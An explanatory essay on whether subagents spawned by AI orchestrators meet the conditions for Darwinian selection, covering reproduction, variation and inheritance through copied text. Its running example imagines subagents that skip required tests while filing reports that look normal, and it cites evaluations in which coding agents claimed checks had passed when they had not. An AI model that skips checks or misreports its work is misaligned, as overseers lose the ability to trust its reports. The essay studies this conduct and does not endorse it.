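# Whether AI orchestrators that create subagents meet the conditions for Darwinian selection

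## What happens when an AI agent creates subagents, and what does Darwinian selection require?

An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task, creates other agents, called subagents, to do the parts, and combines their results. The subagents usually run on the same underlying model. *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, can run tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel in a single session.

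Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more offspring become more common. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals, but the idea isn't limited to living things. Whether it could operate among subagents depends on how AI agents create them and what selection requires of any population.

### What an agent is

Every such agent has a language model at its centre, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Running the model after training does not change its weights, only the text it works from, which engineers call its context window. This text includes the instructions, the conversation so far, the contents of opened files and the output of commands.

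A model alone can only produce text. It becomes an agent when a program gives it tools, such as the ability to edit files or run commands, and calls it in a loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent fixing failing tests. On the first turn, the model outputs a request to run the tests, and the program runs them and adds the output (three failures) to the context window. On the second, the model outputs a request to read the faulty file and its tests. On the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth, it writes a closing message with no tool request, which ends the loop.

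*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces any agent to four components: instruction, context, tools and model. When all the agents share one model and one set of tools, they can differ only in their instruction and context, which are both text. Changing text alone can change behaviour. In one of the paper's experiments, a second model repeatedly rewrote the orchestrator's instruction based on earlier runs, without changing the weights. Success on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, rose by about 3%, and the average cost fell by 18.5%. So if anything evolves among the subagents of a running system, it must be passed on through text, because the weights don't change during the run.

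### One run, and two subagents that skip the tests

Suppose a company wants to move a large program from one software framework to another. Agents now do this kind of work routinely. Anthropic reports in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that one developer used Claude Code to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another, producing a million lines of code in less than two weeks.

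The orchestrator first reads enough of the code to divide the job into ten parts. For each part, it writes a brief that tells a new subagent to convert a particular directory, follow certain conventions, and run the tests before reporting back. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a new subagent in Claude Code starts with the brief, standing instructions for agents of its type and, in most cases, the project's own instruction files. It doesn't get the orchestrator's conversation unless it is a fork, which starts with a full copy.

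Each subagent then runs its own loop, perhaps for dozens of turns, and may create subagents of its own down to a fixed depth. When it finishes, it returns a report. Only this report enters the orchestrator's context window, not the subagent's false starts or command output. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes an orchestrator design in which the subagent then terminates. Claude Code, however, keeps the subagent's conversation and can resume most kinds of finished subagent from it. The orchestrator merges the ten results, runs whatever checks it has, and either ends the job or creates more subagents for the remaining work.

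Suppose two of the ten agents start skipping the test step. They began with the same brief as the other eight, but each ran into a slow set of tests, converted a few files without running it, and kept doing so because it saved time. Their reports look much like the others'. They are drifted variants, agents whose working instructions or habits have come to differ from the ones they were first given.

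This example is partly realistic. Agents skip checks often enough to make it fair, though outright false completion looks rarer. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, found failures to carry out required checks in at least 10 of 32 reviews. Some agents ran narrower tests than the instructions called for, and some reported that all checks had passed when they had not. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), the share of trials in which an agent ran its own finished program at least once ranged from 100% for Sonnet 4.6 to zero for Gemini Flash. Those are different models, so the range doesn't show how much ten copies of one model would differ. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It tested 14 agent configurations on small coding jobs that each contained a tempting shortcut, and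 in 12 runs each, most configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. In plain words:

1. The members of a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
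3. Those differences pass from parents to offspring (inheritance).

Lewontin's list deliberately leaves a good deal out. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, and he counted cultural transmission alongside genes. He also didn't require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster. The population doesn't have to be alive, either. Lewontin cited experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare RNA molecules copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme and with occasional errors. When the experimenters added a chemical that slowed copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present.

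The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, corrects the third principle. Lewontin's original wording required offspring to inherit fitness itself, but they only need to inherit the trait. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction. Godfrey-Smith summarizes evolution by natural selection as change due to variation that causes different rates of reproduction and that offspring inherit.

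The word "rates" matters because a habit that saves time can give a type more descendants even when every individual has the same number of offspring. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types whose members each split into two offspring, one type every day and the other every two days. After four days, one founder of the fast type has 16 descendants and one founder of the slow type has 4.

A calculation for the migration shows why selection needs all three conditions. Suppose the ten subagents finish and the orchestrator creates a second wave for the next stretch of code, basing each new brief on the working notes of one earlier subagent. Assume for now that this makes the earlier subagent a parent, whose fitness, w, is the number of second-wave agents that inherit from it. The two skippers, who finished early, each supply notes for two new agents, and the eight careful subagents each supply notes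 for one, so the second wave has twelve members. If the notes always pass on the habit, four of the twelve skip the tests, and the share of skippers rises from 20% to 33%.

If all ten subagents ran the tests, there would be no variation, and it would make no difference whose notes the orchestrator copied. If each of the ten supplied one successor, there would be no difference in fitness, and two in ten would still skip the tests. Without inheritance, the skippers would still supply four of the twelve successors, but their notes would contain nothing about skipping the tests. Those four would read an instruction to run the tests and follow it, so the share of skippers would fall to zero.

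One process that falls just short of Darwinian selection matters especially for orchestrators, because they end agents so freely. If the orchestrator notices the two skippers and shuts them down, the share of skippers also falls to zero, but no agent has reproduced. Godfrey-Smith calls this culling and treats it as at most a part of selection.

Lewontin later called the three conditions necessary as well as sufficient, in a passage that a textbook chapter by Godfrey-Smith, *Evolution and Natural Selection*, reproduces. Sufficiency turns out to be too strong a claim. The reason is easiest to see in the Price equation, a general piece of bookkeeping for change between generations:

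Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄) · Δz]

Here z is the trait (1 for an agent that skips the tests, 0 for one that runs them), a bar marks an average over the population, and Δz is the average trait of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own trait. The first term measures how strongly the trait is associated with fitness. The second measures how far offspring differ from their parents, giving more weight to parents with more offspring. In the migration, the first term is 0.13. With perfect copying, the second is zero and the share of skippers rises by 13 percentage points, as before. If the habit survives in only 60% of the copies, the second term becomes −0.13 and the share stays at 20% on average, even though variation, fitness differences and inheritance are all present. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case with the same structure, from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which offspring strongly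 resemble their parents but a steady slippage in copying cancels the whole effect of selection.

### Selection, chance change and drift

A variant can also become more common by luck. Suppose the second wave has ten members and the orchestrator picks the parent of each at random, so that skipping the tests brings no advantage. There is still about a 12% chance that four or more of the new agents descend from the two skippers, at least doubling the skippers' share, and an 11% chance that none do and the habit dies out. Biologists call this kind of chance change genetic drift. It is slow in a population of millions, but among ten subagents it can easily be mistaken for selection.

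Philosophers disagree about how selection relates to chance change. Jeler, in *Two kinds of drift?*, describes one camp that treats them as distinct processes, with selection as discriminate sampling and chance change as indiscriminate sampling, and another that treats them as two aspects of a single process. To tell them apart in a given case, Godfrey-Smith uses a causal test. For a change to count as selection, differences in the trait must be part of the reason for the differences in reproduction. He rejects a statistical test, which would attribute any departure from the expected number of offspring to chance, because an outcome can match the expected number by accident.

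The causal test also distinguishes traits under selection from traits that spread only because they occur alongside them. Suppose the two skippers also write unusually clear notes, and the orchestrator copies them for that reason. Test-skipping will spread, but selection is acting on clarity. These effects are hard to separate in organisms, but with software an experimenter can, at least in principle, rerun the job with only test-skipping removed and count the successors.

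AI researchers use the word "drift" in a different sense, for an agent's gradual departure from the instructions it started with. From here on, "drift" has only this sense. For example, when a context window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. A subagent could lose the line about running the tests this way. Drift happens to a single agent and doesn't require reproduction. If six more of the ten subagents lost the same line, eight would be skipping the tests even though no agent had yet reproduced. A biologist would compare that to mutation, because it supplies variation that selection might later act on.

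Whether orchestrators' subagents meet Lewontin's conditions at all is therefore a separate question from whether they meet them strongly enough to change what the agents do. The bar for meeting them at all is low. On Godfrey-Smith's account, inheritance requires only that parents and offspring resemble each other more than randomly chosen members of different generations do, and a few copied sentences might be enough. Whether selection changes what the agents do depends on the size of the fitness gap, the reliability of the copying, and the number of generations in a run. With the twofold advantage assumed above and perfect copying, the skippers make up half the population after two waves. If copying is only 60% reliable, they remain at a fifth of the population however many waves follow.

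## Is creating a subagent a form of reproduction?

The migration example rests on the assumption that a subagent is the parent of any new agent whose brief includes the subagent's notes. That assumption needs an argument, because fitness is a count of offspring, and selection cannot occur if nothing in the system reproduces.

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, starts from a definition of reproduction close to common sense. Reproduction is the creation of a new individual, caused mainly by one or more existing individuals, its parents, which are of broadly the same kind. This definition excludes the growth of an existing individual, the appearance of something with no definite parents, and the production of waste and artifacts. Godfrey-Smith adds that it could apply to non-biological things.

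A subagent is plainly something new, since it runs in a new loop with its own context window. Its parent is less obvious. It could be the model's weights, the running agent that requested the subagent, a piece of text, or the whole run with all its agents. Under one well-known account of reproduction, none of the four counts as a parent, because none passes any matter to its offspring.

### Must a parent hand over matter?

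Griesemer (2000), in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, requires material overlap: some parts of the offspring must once have been parts of the parent. He compares a photocopy of a painting with half of the torn canvas. Both resemble the original, but only the half-canvas was once part of it. Cutting a loaf of bread in two also produces material overlap, but it isn't reproduction. Griesemer therefore also requires development, which he defines minimally as acquiring the capacity to reproduce. The parts that parents pass on must let the offspring develop in this sense, or the parents have made only a "bodily byproduct".

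A subagent has no material overlap with its creator. The creator sends the brief as a message, and Griesemer explains why messages differ from eggs. An egg carries much of the machinery the new organism needs, while a blueprint carries almost none and works only if the receiver can already act on it. A brief is like a blueprint in this way, and it can be three paragraphs long because the model that receives it can already read English, write code and use the tools.

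Godfrey-Smith objects to the overlap requirement using the example of retroviruses, such as HIV. A virus particle enters a cell and causes it to copy the viral genetic sequence into the cell's DNA. The cell later transcribes the sequence back into RNA and builds the proteins for new particles. Apart from accidental recycling, no part of a new particle was ever part of the old one. Yet retroviruses evolve by natural selection, and small variations pass reliably from parent to offspring. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction, because the parent determines the offspring's structure without contributing its material.

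In a conference abstract, *Scaffolded Development*, Griesemer (2013) maintains that HIV is a proper reproducer whose development depends on help from its surroundings, and that its material relations to its offspring are more complex than a split between matter and form allows. Babcock (2019), in *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?*, reconstructs this reply more fully. Griesemer suggests that the virus takes ownership of the cell's molecules as it assembles them, just as an animal makes food part of itself by digesting it, and so the virus does pass on matter of its own. Babcock extends the idea to laboratory machines that build yeast chromosomes out of purchased chemicals.

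If ownership extends that far, it is hard to see why it should exclude software, since an agent that causes a server to write a brief into memory would own that memory in much the same sense. The overlap requirement therefore doesn't settle whether subagents count, because a strict reading excludes both them and HIV, while a loose one includes both. Griesemer also used overlap for a different purpose, to distinguish biological from cultural evolution. Formal reproduction is enough for a question about selection, because the Price equation includes how many offspring each parent has and how closely they resemble it, but not what carries the resemblance. Development is a separate issue because it doesn't depend on physical material, and many subagents lack it.

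### What the harness does

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, contains its own machinery for reproducing. A collective reproducer, such as a human body, consists of parts that can themselves reproduce. A scaffolded reproducer depends on machinery outside itself, and Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, gives viruses and genes as examples. He doesn't claim that the borders between these kinds are sharp. Mitochondria, for example, which descend from bacteria and now live inside our cells, retain only remnants of an independent capacity to reproduce.

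Creating a subagent is like viral reproduction in that outside machinery does all the copying. For a subagent, that machinery is the harness, the program that supplies an agent's tools and runs its loop. When an orchestrator "creates" a subagent, the model only produces text requesting one. The harness then fills a new context window and begins calling the model. A virus likewise supplies a genetic sequence, which the cell uses to make new viruses. Without a harness, the subagent's instructions are as inert as a virus outside a cell.

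The forum post *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* similarly applies a biological concept to AI, explicitly as an experiment. It defines a scaffolded agent as one that achieves its goals only by relying on "agentic machinery" that is not its own. This definition covers only how agents act, but language-model agents seem to be scaffolded in both how they act and how they multiply.

A brief differs from a virus, however. The viral genome codes for proteins that make the cell produce more virus, whereas a brief does nothing to cause its own copying, which happens only if an agent decides to reuse it. This passivity might suggest that a brief cannot be part of a Darwinian process.

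Rainey (2023), an evolutionary biologist, argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that outside structure can impose variation, reproduction and heredity on things that lack these properties on their own. His example is a pond in which bacteria form mats around scattered reeds. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, so they can differ. When one mat collapses, cells drifting from another recolonize the empty reed, and the new mat resembles the one its founders came from. The spacing of the reeds gives the mats parents and offspring, although the cells have no innate tendency to form collectives.

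Rainey also reports a laboratory version. Experimenters put equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria into each of 60 wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the rest. A community of bacteria in a well can't reproduce itself, but the experimenters gave each chosen community two offspring by transferring the samples. When they chose communities at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every one after 35 rounds. When they chose those closest to an even mixture, mixed communities persisted. Rainey applies the same reasoning to personal AI devices, which don't reproduce but would if a rule required people to copy the contents of a parent's device onto the child's.

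An orchestrator and its harness are a scaffold of this kind. They keep subagents in separate context windows, end some, start others, and may copy text from old ones to new. Depending on them doesn't prevent a subagent from having offspring, but how an engineer set up the system largely determines whether it has any. The experiment with the wells also shows that a scaffold can provide parentage with very little inheritance. At the start, an offspring community had little chance of resembling its parent, because a small sample could easily contain the wrong mixture.

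### Weights, agents, text and runs

The weights are the easiest candidate to rule out. Ten subagents on one model send ten streams of text through the same weights, so creating a subagent need not copy them. An operator may load the weights onto more machines when demand rises, and those copies can themselves be copied indefinitely. But the weights stay fixed during a run, so the copies never vary.

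Change from one model to its successor is slower and works differently. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes today's language models as "persistence without descent", because developers retrain and update them and the models do not reproduce independently. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, derives results about selection between lineages of models, but only by assuming heredity, variation and selection.

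Ten subagents running on one set of weights are ten individuals for the purpose of counting offspring, because exact duplicates can still be distinct. They could instead be seen as parts of one individual, which is how the biologist Daniel Janzen saw dandelions. Dandelion seeds are often clones of the parent plant, and Janzen regarded all the dandelions of one clone as a single scattered organism, in effect a large tree that didn't have to grow a trunk. Godfrey-Smith replies that by this standard bacteria don't reproduce when they divide, unless they happen to mutate, and yet bacteria obviously evolve.

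The running agent is a better candidate. A new subagent receives a brief from its creator or, if it is a fork, the creator's conversation, and the harness does the copying in both cases. Griesemer requires that offspring be able to acquire the capacity to reproduce, and whether a subagent can do so depends on what it is allowed to do. A worker that has no tool for creating agents, and whose text nobody reuses, can never acquire that capacity, so it is a byproduct of the orchestrator, however similar the two are. A worker that does have the tool is close to what Griesemer calls null development, the limiting case in which a thing can reproduce as soon as it exists.

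Some events only look like births. If the harness resumes a finished subagent from its stored conversation, the same agent continues. If an agent with a nearly full context window writes a handover note for one replacement, the replacement is a new agent, but the number of agents doesn't increase. Godfrey-Smith discusses the biological counterpart, metamorphosis, in which a caterpillar can become at most one butterfly. If each parent can have only one successor, fitness can differ only if some lineages end, so selection can continue only while the population keeps shrinking.

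Text can be copied in more ways than the other candidates, though some of these ways are better examples of replication than others. Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). A template, the stored definition from which a harness makes all subagents of one type, would meet this definition as soon as the harness used it. But the same entry describes a stricter condition from Kim Sterelny and two colleagues, who require copies of copies. Subagents made from a template are all copied from the same original, so if one changes, later subagents don't inherit the change. Templates form lineages only if agents can write new templates from old ones.

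A file in shared memory that every agent reads is even less like a parent. Griesemer divides the things an organism needs into those that each generation makes anew and those that persist, such as the sun. A project's instruction file belongs to the second group. When an agent edits it, every later reader may behave differently, but this is because the whole population's environment has changed, not because one variant has reproduced more than another.

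Notes that go into new briefs, by contrast, can lead to more notes. In the migration, a second-wave subagent whose brief draws on earlier notes writes its own notes, which can go into the briefs of a third wave. This cycle runs from notes to brief to agent and back to notes, and its stages look nothing alike. Such cycles are common in biology. A fern, for example, releases spores that grow into small, flat, heart-shaped plants, and these produce the next generation of ferns. Godfrey-Smith argues from such cases that each stage need not resemble the one before, provided the cycle reliably repeats.

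A new subagent can be the offspring of an earlier one even though the orchestrator created it. Growers have propagated Pinot meunier, a champagne grape, from cuttings for hundreds of years, and each new vine descends from the vine that was cut, not from the grower. Babcock reaches a similar conclusion about synthetic yeast genomes. Researchers and their machines assemble the genome, but it belongs to the yeast's lineage because its sequence came from the yeast, and the lineage has passed through the machines as information. Likewise, when an orchestrator copies an earlier subagent's notes into a new subagent's brief, the new subagent descends from the earlier one. If the orchestrator ignores the notes and writes the brief from its own plan, the earlier subagent has no offspring because it contributed nothing.

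The same grape has separate layers of cells in its growing tips, one of which carries a mutation, and each cutting takes all the layers with it. As a result, a cell in the outermost layer of a French vine is more closely related to outermost cells in New Zealand than to the cell next to it in a deeper layer. The parts of a brief can also have different ancestries. One sentence may come from the notes of a subagent that skipped the tests and the next from a subagent that ran them, so it is safer to trace the ancestry of each sentence than that of the whole agent. If the orchestrator blends ten reports into a single page of advice, every worker is a partial parent of every successor, and there may be no useful way to say which worker had more offspring.

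The whole run has some features of an organism, since it grows from a single root and its agents divide the labour. Godfrey-Smith lists three marks of genuine reproduction in collectives: a narrowing of the life cycle to something like one cell, a division between parts that can found a new collective and parts that cannot, and overall integration. An ordinary run starts narrowly enough and may be well integrated, but it delivers its result and stops without founding another run. Starting the job again from the original prompt doesn't change this, because the prompt is then a template and the second run inherits nothing from the first. Runs would have offspring if someone treated them as Rainey's colleagues treated the wells, ending some and seeding several new runs with the records of others. Even then they would not be collective reproducers in the strict sense, since their parts can't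 reproduce with machinery of their own.

### Workers that report and end

The strongest argument against calling any subagent creation reproduction comes from the most common arrangement, which engineers call a fan-out. An orchestrator creates ten workers, each does its part and reports back, and the job ends. Some workers may be much better than others, but none leaves a successor, so they all have a fitness of zero. The Price equation divides each agent's fitness by the average, so it is undefined when the average is zero. The orchestrator did create ten agents, but it was the only member of its generation, so there were no others whose fitness could differ from its own.

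A body growing its tissues looks much the same. It produces huge numbers of cells, and none outside the line that leads to eggs and sperm can naturally found a new human. Godfrey-Smith describes such cells as partly "de-Darwinized". They still vary, divide and pass traits to their daughter cells, but an advantage that one gains over another has little long-term effect, because that depends on the reproduction of whole bodies. Single-use workers are even less Darwinian. Most body cells come from a long series of cell divisions, whereas a worker in a plain fan-out is one step from the root and never divides. A mature red blood cell, which has lost its nucleus and cannot divide, is a closer match. On this view, creating a subagent is a form of growth, because it enlarges a run that ends when its work is done.

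The objection holds for a plain fan-out, but it wrongly assumes that this is the only way to use subagents. Strawberries show what more Darwinian selection would require. A strawberry plant sends out runners that root and become new plants, and botanists have long argued over whether this is reproduction or only growth. Godfrey-Smith thinks the label matters less than whether the new plants vary, differ in how many further plants they produce, and pass on their differences. If they do, the ingredients for Darwinian change are present, and a merely "reproduction-like process" is enough.

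In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, the Conductor, to write workflows for larger models. For each step, the Conductor chooses a worker, writes its subtask, and lists which earlier answers the worker may see. In one version, it can choose itself as a worker. The inner Conductor receives its parent's output and the previous agent's response, and it can either return an answer or set up a new workflow, up to a maximum number of calls. An agent can therefore make another of the same kind, pass it text, and give it the power to do the same, which satisfies everything in Griesemer's definition of reproduction except the transfer of matter from parent to offspring. However, the calls described in the paper seem to follow one another in a single line, so there is descent but no multiplication, and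 one variant can't outbreed another within a job.

A branching design allows some agents to have more descendants than others. If every agent can create up to three others and the harness allows four levels below the root, the successive generations can have 3, 9, 27 and 81 members. An agent near the top that tends to split its work more finely will have more descendants than its siblings. However, the depth limit ends every lineage at the same level, and the 81 agents at the bottom are single-use workers like those in a fan-out. A single fork likewise adds only one generation, though it inherits unusually much from its parent. A lineage of forks exists only where the harness lets a fork create agents or lets the orchestrator fork it again.

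The migration's subagents can all sit one level below the orchestrator and still have grandchildren, provided each wave's briefs draw on identifiable notes from the wave before. Each wave then adds a generation, regardless of any limit on nesting depth, until the run ends, which is usually what stops the count. The immune system is a useful comparison. Within one body, the cells that make antibodies mutate at a high rate, and those that recognize an invader multiply. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry grants that this has all the characteristics of a selection process, yet the body's accumulated adaptations die with it. Similarly, what subagents inherit through notes is lost if the harness deletes the notes when the job is done. If the notes go into shared memory and a later orchestrator writes them into new briefs, the lineage can outlive the run, as a few transmissible cancers have outlived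 the animals in which they arose.

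## How can copies of the same model differ in ways selection could act on?

Subagents that run on the same weights can still differ in the text they work from, and selection could act on those differences. If the weights alone determined behaviour, it would make no difference which of ten subagents supplied the notes for the next wave. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) lists standing instructions, memory files and configurations as text that agents could pass to descendants. It compares edits to this text with mutations and treats the model's training as a baseline that every generation shares. How much the copies differ in practice depends on how strongly that shared training keeps their behaviour alike.

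### Where the differences come from

Random sampling can make two copies behave differently even when they start with the same text. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. With the randomness switched off, copies that read the same text tend to do the same thing. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), four copies of a small model set prices in a simulated market. They played identically with the randomness off, so the experimenters switched to a temperature of 0.7.

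A small random difference between copies can grow because each agent's output becomes part of its next input. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) models each action as a draw from a probability distribution, so chance can enter on every turn. Two copies that open different files on the third turn may have little text in common by the thirtieth. Repeated runs can differ even on short tasks. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) compared 3,652 pairs of repeated trials on the same question and found different outcomes in 13% of them.

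In the migration, the ten subagents start with different text. Each brief names a different directory, and the orchestrator may word the briefs differently, with "run the full tests" in one and "make sure nothing breaks" in another. The subagents then read different files and get different tool results. One directory's tests might finish in ten seconds, while another's take twenty minutes. Some subagents also write notes as they work, and a line such as "full tests time out, check types only" will influence everything the agent does afterward. The orchestrator may also use several templates or models in one run, perhaps with a cheaper model for the easy directories.

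### Differences in the agent and differences in the task

Selection can act only on differences that a successor could inherit, and many differences among subagents come from their tasks instead. Biologists have to make the same distinction when plants are tall on one hillside and short on another. They run a common-garden experiment, growing seeds from both hillsides in the same soil. If the difference in height disappears, the hillsides' soil caused it.

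An engineer could test whether a difference between subagents is heritable. She would take the notes of one subagent that skipped tests and one that was careful, put each set into a brief for the same new directory, and run each brief many times to average out random variation from sampling. If the agents given the first set of notes skip tests more often, the difference lies in text that later subagents can inherit.

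Whether the skipping carries over to successors depends on what the two skippers wrote down. If their notes only list the files they converted, a successor in a directory with fast tests will probably run them, because the skipping was a response to slow tests. If the notes contain the line about checking types only, a successor may follow it even where the tests take ten seconds. A difference that began in the task has then become part of the text that agents inherit. Biologists call this the inheritance of acquired characteristics. It is rare in genetic inheritance but ordinary for subagents, because their notes record what happened to them.

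Some of the other differences between copies can also be inherited, and some can't. The effects of random token sampling can be inherited only if they reach the notes or the harness forks the agent. The directory named in a brief is part of the task, but a loose instruction about testing can pass to successors if the orchestrator reuses the wording. A choice of model is inheritable if it is in a template that agents copy and edit, but not if the orchestrator chooses a model for each job based on difficulty.

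Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured a similar division on a much simpler task. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates, and split each error into three parts:

e = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's overall bias, c is the extra error shared by all its answers to one question, and u is the remaining error, which varies between answers. For the typical model, the question accounted for 91% of the variance in error, and the remainder behaved like independent noise. If subagents resemble these models, most of the visible difference between ten agents working on ten directories comes from the directories. But the comparison may understate the variety in long runs, where early differences have time to grow, as they don't in a single estimate.

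### Why a model's rewriting is not blind

Biologists describe genetic mutation as blind, meaning that mutations don't arise because they would be useful. A language model that turns old notes into a new brief can change the text to suit a goal, so its changes aren't blind in this sense. Even without a goal, the model's biases make some changes more likely than others.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 agents, with the same model at every step, and told each agent to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Every text had exactly one successor, so the texts changed without selection. Toxicity fell quickly to nearly zero, whatever the starting text. Average length fell with some models and rose with others. Perez and colleagues use the term "attractor" for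 the point towards which a property moves. Open-ended instructions pulled text towards attractors more strongly than an instruction to rephrase. All six models are now old, so newer models may have different attractors.

To locate an attractor, they fitted a straight line with intercept I and slope s, final value = I + s × initial value. If s is between −1 and 1, repeated rewriting converges on I/(1 − s), faster the closer s is to zero.

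The same arithmetic applies to the migration. Suppose each of the ten subagents supplies notes for exactly one successor, so all have the same fitness. The orchestrator's model tends to write short briefs, so when it rewrites the notes, it drops the instruction to run the tests 30% of the time. It restores a missing instruction 10% of the time. If agents without the instruction skip the tests, the expected share of skippers in the next wave is 0.3 + 0.6 × the present share. Starting from 20%, the share rises to 42%, then 55%, then 63%, and settles at 75%.

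No agent has more successors than another, so the first term of the Price equation is zero and the whole change comes from the second. The percentages alone could wrongly suggest that skipping the tests was an advantage. If the two rates were swapped, the share would settle at 25%. Biased rewriting also uses up variation. Here, the expected difference between a skipper's lineage and a careful agent's shrinks by 40% with each rewrite, until knowing an agent's ancestry barely helps predict whether it skips the tests.

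Experiments on selection therefore need a control group in which a model rewrites the text but success has no effect on reproduction. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included one, and its accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The increase was not statistically significant, but it meant the researchers could not rule out a rewriting bias.

### How alike the copies are

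Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement of similarity in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, with a good deal of randomness in the sampling, and scored how close in meaning each pair of answers was. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average score exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

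Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, found almost the same average similarity with 15 newer models but dispute what it means. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so even pairs that expressed different ideas typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The 2025 answers still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did, so the shared features don't explain all of the similarity.

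Rare answers matter at least as much to selection as the average answer, because a variant has to exist before it can spread but doesn't have to be common. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river, but there were also many rarer comparisons. Rewording the request made the most common idea less dominant but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas. Different briefs may therefore do more to change how common the existing variants are than to create new ones.

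Errors provide a stricter test, because two differently worded answers can contain the same mistake. If the errors of N agents have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth only

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same small model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and with this correlation no number of copies could be worth more than 1.5. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar ceiling and notes that varied prompts cannot remove errors common to every agent. They can reduce the correlation, however. Begin and colleagues lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 by giving ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert. Raising the temperature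 from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered it from 0.85 to 0.54. Both of these sources of variation are therefore real, even if neither makes the copies independent.

Copies of more capable models also seem to make the same mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had models read transcripts of the card game Hanabi and infer which convention each player used for hints. Where the transcript contained evidence about a player, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11%. But the chance that three copies were all wrong about the same player fell only from 16% to 9%. Opus 5.5 made fewer mistakes, but its copies shared a larger proportion of them. By the paper's measure, three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers, and three copies of Opus 5.5 to 1.11. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to this overlap.

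Communication tends to make copies even more alike. In the experiments by Fortuna and Bertalanič, three rounds of debate removed 93% of the spread within a team but barely changed the shared error. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that agents often succeeded and failed together more when they debated or passed messages along a chain than when they worked separately. Keeping context windows isolated preserves whatever differences arise between copies.

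Mixing models of different strength produces much larger differences in reliability than using copies of one model. Wang and Mannby had strong orchestrators delegate the reading of files that contained misleading records. With the same strong model as subagent, the system gave the wrong answer in 0 of 180, 1 of 180 and 11 of 540 trials in three harnesses. With a weaker subagent, the figures were 20 of 180, 44 of 180 and 553 of 900. Delegating to an equally strong model therefore added few errors, and most of the rise came from the difference between models. Selection can act on this variation only if successors inherit the choice of model.

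### How much variation a run supplies

None of these experiments measured a working habit such as skipping tests. But if habits behave like errors, copies of a strong model will often develop the same habits. When the tests are slow in every directory, nearly all the subagents may skip them, or nearly none, and either way selection has little variation to act on. A mixture is more likely when only some directories have slow tests. The difference then comes from the task, and later agents can inherit it only if the subagents write it down.

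Large runs can make up for some of this uniformity. Suppose each subagent, whatever its directory, has an independent 1% chance of adding a line about skipping the tests to its notes. The chance of at least one such line is about 10% in a run with ten subagents and 95% in a run with 300. A single line can start a lineage, but only if the orchestrator keeps it when writing the next brief.

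## How much of what a parent agent has become reaches the agents it creates?

A line about skipping the tests can spread only if it passes from one agent's context window to another's. By the time an orchestrator creates its second group of subagents, it has read code, collected ten reports and perhaps picked up habits that nobody asked for. How much of this reaches a new subagent depends on which text the harness copies and whether a model rewrites it first.

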